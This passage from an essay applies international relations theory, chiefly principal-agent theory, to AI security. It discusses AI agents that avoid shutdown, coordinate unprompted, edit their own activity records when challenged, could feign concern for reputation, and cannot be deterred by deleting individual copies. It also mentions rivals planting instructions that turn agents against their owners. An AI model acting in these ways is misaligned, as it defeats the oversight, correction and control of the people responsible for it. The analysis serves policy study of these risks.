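Tang Shiqi and Pang Xun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations*, an article in Chinese, draw a different lesson from the field's limited idea of agency. They argue that international relations has long studied artificial agents, because its theorists treat states and leaders as purely calculating, without emotion or conscience. They think AI is a good reason to bring people back into the theory. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the judgement of individual sailors and airmen helped prevent a catastrophe, but the usual account credits the balance of power. Their argument also suggests that AI could fit the older theories more easily than one might expect. A system that calculated, gathered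 resources and avoided being switched off would match much of Waltz's description of a state, although it would not collect taxes or keep order.

### People and machines together

Slavina (2025), in *AI as a Political Artefact*, avoids classing AI as either an agent or a tool. She takes the word "actant" from actor-network theory, a school of sociology, where it means anything whose presence makes a difference to what happens. An AI system can be an actant without being a person. On this view, danger comes from the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines. When an army or a foreign ministry buys conflict early-warning software, somebody has already chosen the data and decided how many false alarms to tolerate. Those choices affect what officials see before any of them gives an order. The remedy is to open the choices to scrutiny and let people override the system.

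Slavina concedes that actor-network theory has trouble explaining why organisations use the same system differently, as when a military command wants speed and a diplomatic agency wants room to object. For security purposes, a bigger problem is that the theory treats all actants alike. The misleading light at Three Mile Island and the British institute's test agent were both actants, but only the agent reacted to a challenge, editing its earlier activity after someone challenged its code. Spreading agency this widely can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible, which is one of the main arguments for keeping the tool framing.

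### Proxies that stop obeying

States have often given power to agents that might disobey. Salehyan (2010), in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, criticised research on war for a "state-centric bias" because it counted clashes between armies and missed the rebels that governments hire. The most widely used dataset at the time recorded no militarised dispute between Iran and Israel, although Iran had supported Hamas and Hezbollah for years. In another dataset, which starts in 1945, 134 of 285 rebel groups had an explicit or widely accepted foreign patron.

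Salehyan explains these relationships with principal-agent theory, in which a principal gives a task to an agent that has different interests and knows more about its own conduct than the principal does. The principal may pick a bad agent (adverse selection), or the agent may later depart from the principal's wishes (agency slack). For example, Rwanda armed Laurent Kabila's rebels, who overthrew the government of Zaire, but Kabila then expelled his Rwandan advisers and armed Rwanda's enemies. *Agents of Destruction?* (Byman and Kreps, 2010) and *Delegating Terror* (Berkowitz, 2018) apply the theory to states that sponsor terrorists.

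The theory suits AI because it keeps the state, or a company, as principal and still accounts for disobedience by the agent. Salehyan lists three kinds of control: screening, monitoring and sanctions. Screening should be easier with AI because a developer can run the same model through thousands of tests. When Cuba sent Che Guevara to help Kabila start a rebellion in the 1960s, Guevara grew disillusioned and advised against supporting him, but he had only one person to observe. Tests of a model are less useful if the model can recognise them, and a screening mistake matters more because every copy shares the fault.

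A principal can monitor its agents by inspecting them directly or by relying on outsiders to complain. OpenAI learned of the July attack from an outsider, the victim. Principals can also make agents compete so that each has a reason to expose the others, but this is risky with AI agents that have already cooperated without being told to.

Sanctions transfer worst to AI agents. Suppose a rebel group would gain 1 by disobeying its sponsor and lose 10 if the sponsor found out and withdrew its support. If the chance of being found out is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 2, so the group obeys. Now suppose 700 copies of an AI agent share an aim, and the developer deletes any copy it catches disobeying. If losing all 700 would set the aim back by 10, losing one would set it back by about 0.014, and a 20 per cent chance of that would not deter a copy. Shutting down every copy after one offence would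 restore the threat, provided the agents understood it. But it would deprive the developer of its product, and Salehyan notes that a threat is less credible when carrying it out hurts the principal.

A developer can change an AI system's preferences by retraining it, a power that no sponsor of rebels has over its agents. Rwanda could arrest the rebel leader Laurent Nkunda, as it did in 2009, but it could not change his preferences in this way. Rewards in training are more like the upbringing that gives a person tastes than like wages, because the developer normally stops giving them once the system is in use. Principal-agent theory usually takes the agent's preferences as given, so it does little to explain how training goes wrong.

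Under the theory, governments also have a selfish reason to want control. Salehyan points out that a state gains no bargaining power from rebels it can't restrain, because its enemy has no reason to make concessions if the attacks will continue anyway. A government that set AI agents on a rival's banks and could not recall them would gain no bargaining power either. Byman and Kreps note that analysing illicit relationships has different aims from improving governance. For an enemy, one obvious aim is to break the relationship. A rival might try to do this with military AI by planting instructions that turn the agents against their owner.

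Principal-agent theory is little help once the agent no longer needs the principal. Rebels with several patrons care less about losing one, as the Angolan group UNITA did when it had both American and South African support. An AI system running on stolen computers would have no patron at all.

### Enabled and directed war

Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, distinguish two kinds of war that an artificial superintelligence might bring. In an "enabled" war, a state uses the system to seek global domination. In a "directed" war, the system fights for domination on its own behalf. Draper's preprint of the paper adds that an enabled war can turn into a directed one. For instance, a government might train a system for conquest and then lose control of it.

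Carayannis and Draper propose a single treaty as a remedy for both. It would commit states to give up war and would take effect once 40 had ratified it. They draw on research which found that Britain and the United States joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions partly from self-interest and partly from a wish to look civilised. They hope that a superintelligence might care similarly about its standing, and they suggest studying whether a young one could be invited to sign.

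The treaty could make enabled war less likely for the usual reasons that treaties work, but those reasons may not apply to directed war. States care about their reputation because they need other states' cooperation, while Erskine expects a machine to be largely indifferent to human norms. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence would care about its reputation, and it might only pretend to. Carayannis and Draper themselves see little hope for much of humanity if a superintelligence took a purely realist view of power.

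### Another row or a new theory?

| Approach | Who or what can cause danger | Whose security counts | Remedy | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism model | States and non-state groups | States and their people | Policing, pressure on host states, threats to a group's cause | Attackers with no political cause |
| Copenhagen School | Anything an audience accepts as a threat | Whatever people say must survive | Ordinary politics where possible | How real the danger is |
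| Existential security | Human activity and inventions | Humanity | Agreement among great powers | Anyone to act for humanity |
| Moral agency | People and institutions, perhaps machines later | People | Keeping people answerable | Systems with aims nobody chose |
| Agency spread across people and machines | Whole arrangements of both | The analyst has to choose | Open design, power to override | The difference between a faulty part and an evasive one |
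| Principal-agent theory | Agents that depart from orders | The principal | Screening, monitoring, sanctions | Agents that need no principal |
| Enabled and directed war | States or a superintelligence | Humanity | A peace treaty | A reason for the machine to comply |

Several of these cases require only another entry in a list of threats, because the actor is still a terrorist using an AI model or a state waging AI-enabled war. AI agents that nobody directed also deserve an entry. The American agencies that defined "control incidents" in October 2026 added one without a theory of what such agents want. The change is modest, but investigators who lack that entry will attribute the agents' actions to someone else.

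Principal-agent theory needs more work. Scholars would have to treat the agent's preferences as something the principal partly makes, often badly, and would need computer scientists to explain how this happens. They could do this and still keep the state in its usual role.

Deciding what counts as one actor is harder. For the agents that attacked Hugging Face, Erskine's test for institutions is more helpful than her test for machines. The agents had a crude system of holds and vetoes, but one hardly waited for objections, and new agents had to start again when OpenAI wiped the first message board. By her standard they were probably closer to a loose coalition than to an institution. The answer affects the remedy, because removing a leader may cripple a small gang but do little to a group in which any copy can take over.

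No existing theory explains how to deter or bargain with a system that acquired its aims in training and has no sponsor to call it off. Scholars would need a new theory only if such systems lasted. Waltz kept states at the centre of his theory because they set the terms on which companies and everyone else operate. An AI system still operates on those terms if a company can switch it off or a government can order the company to do so. Waltz's theory would be hard to defend if governments had to adjust to an AI system for years, as they adjust to one another.
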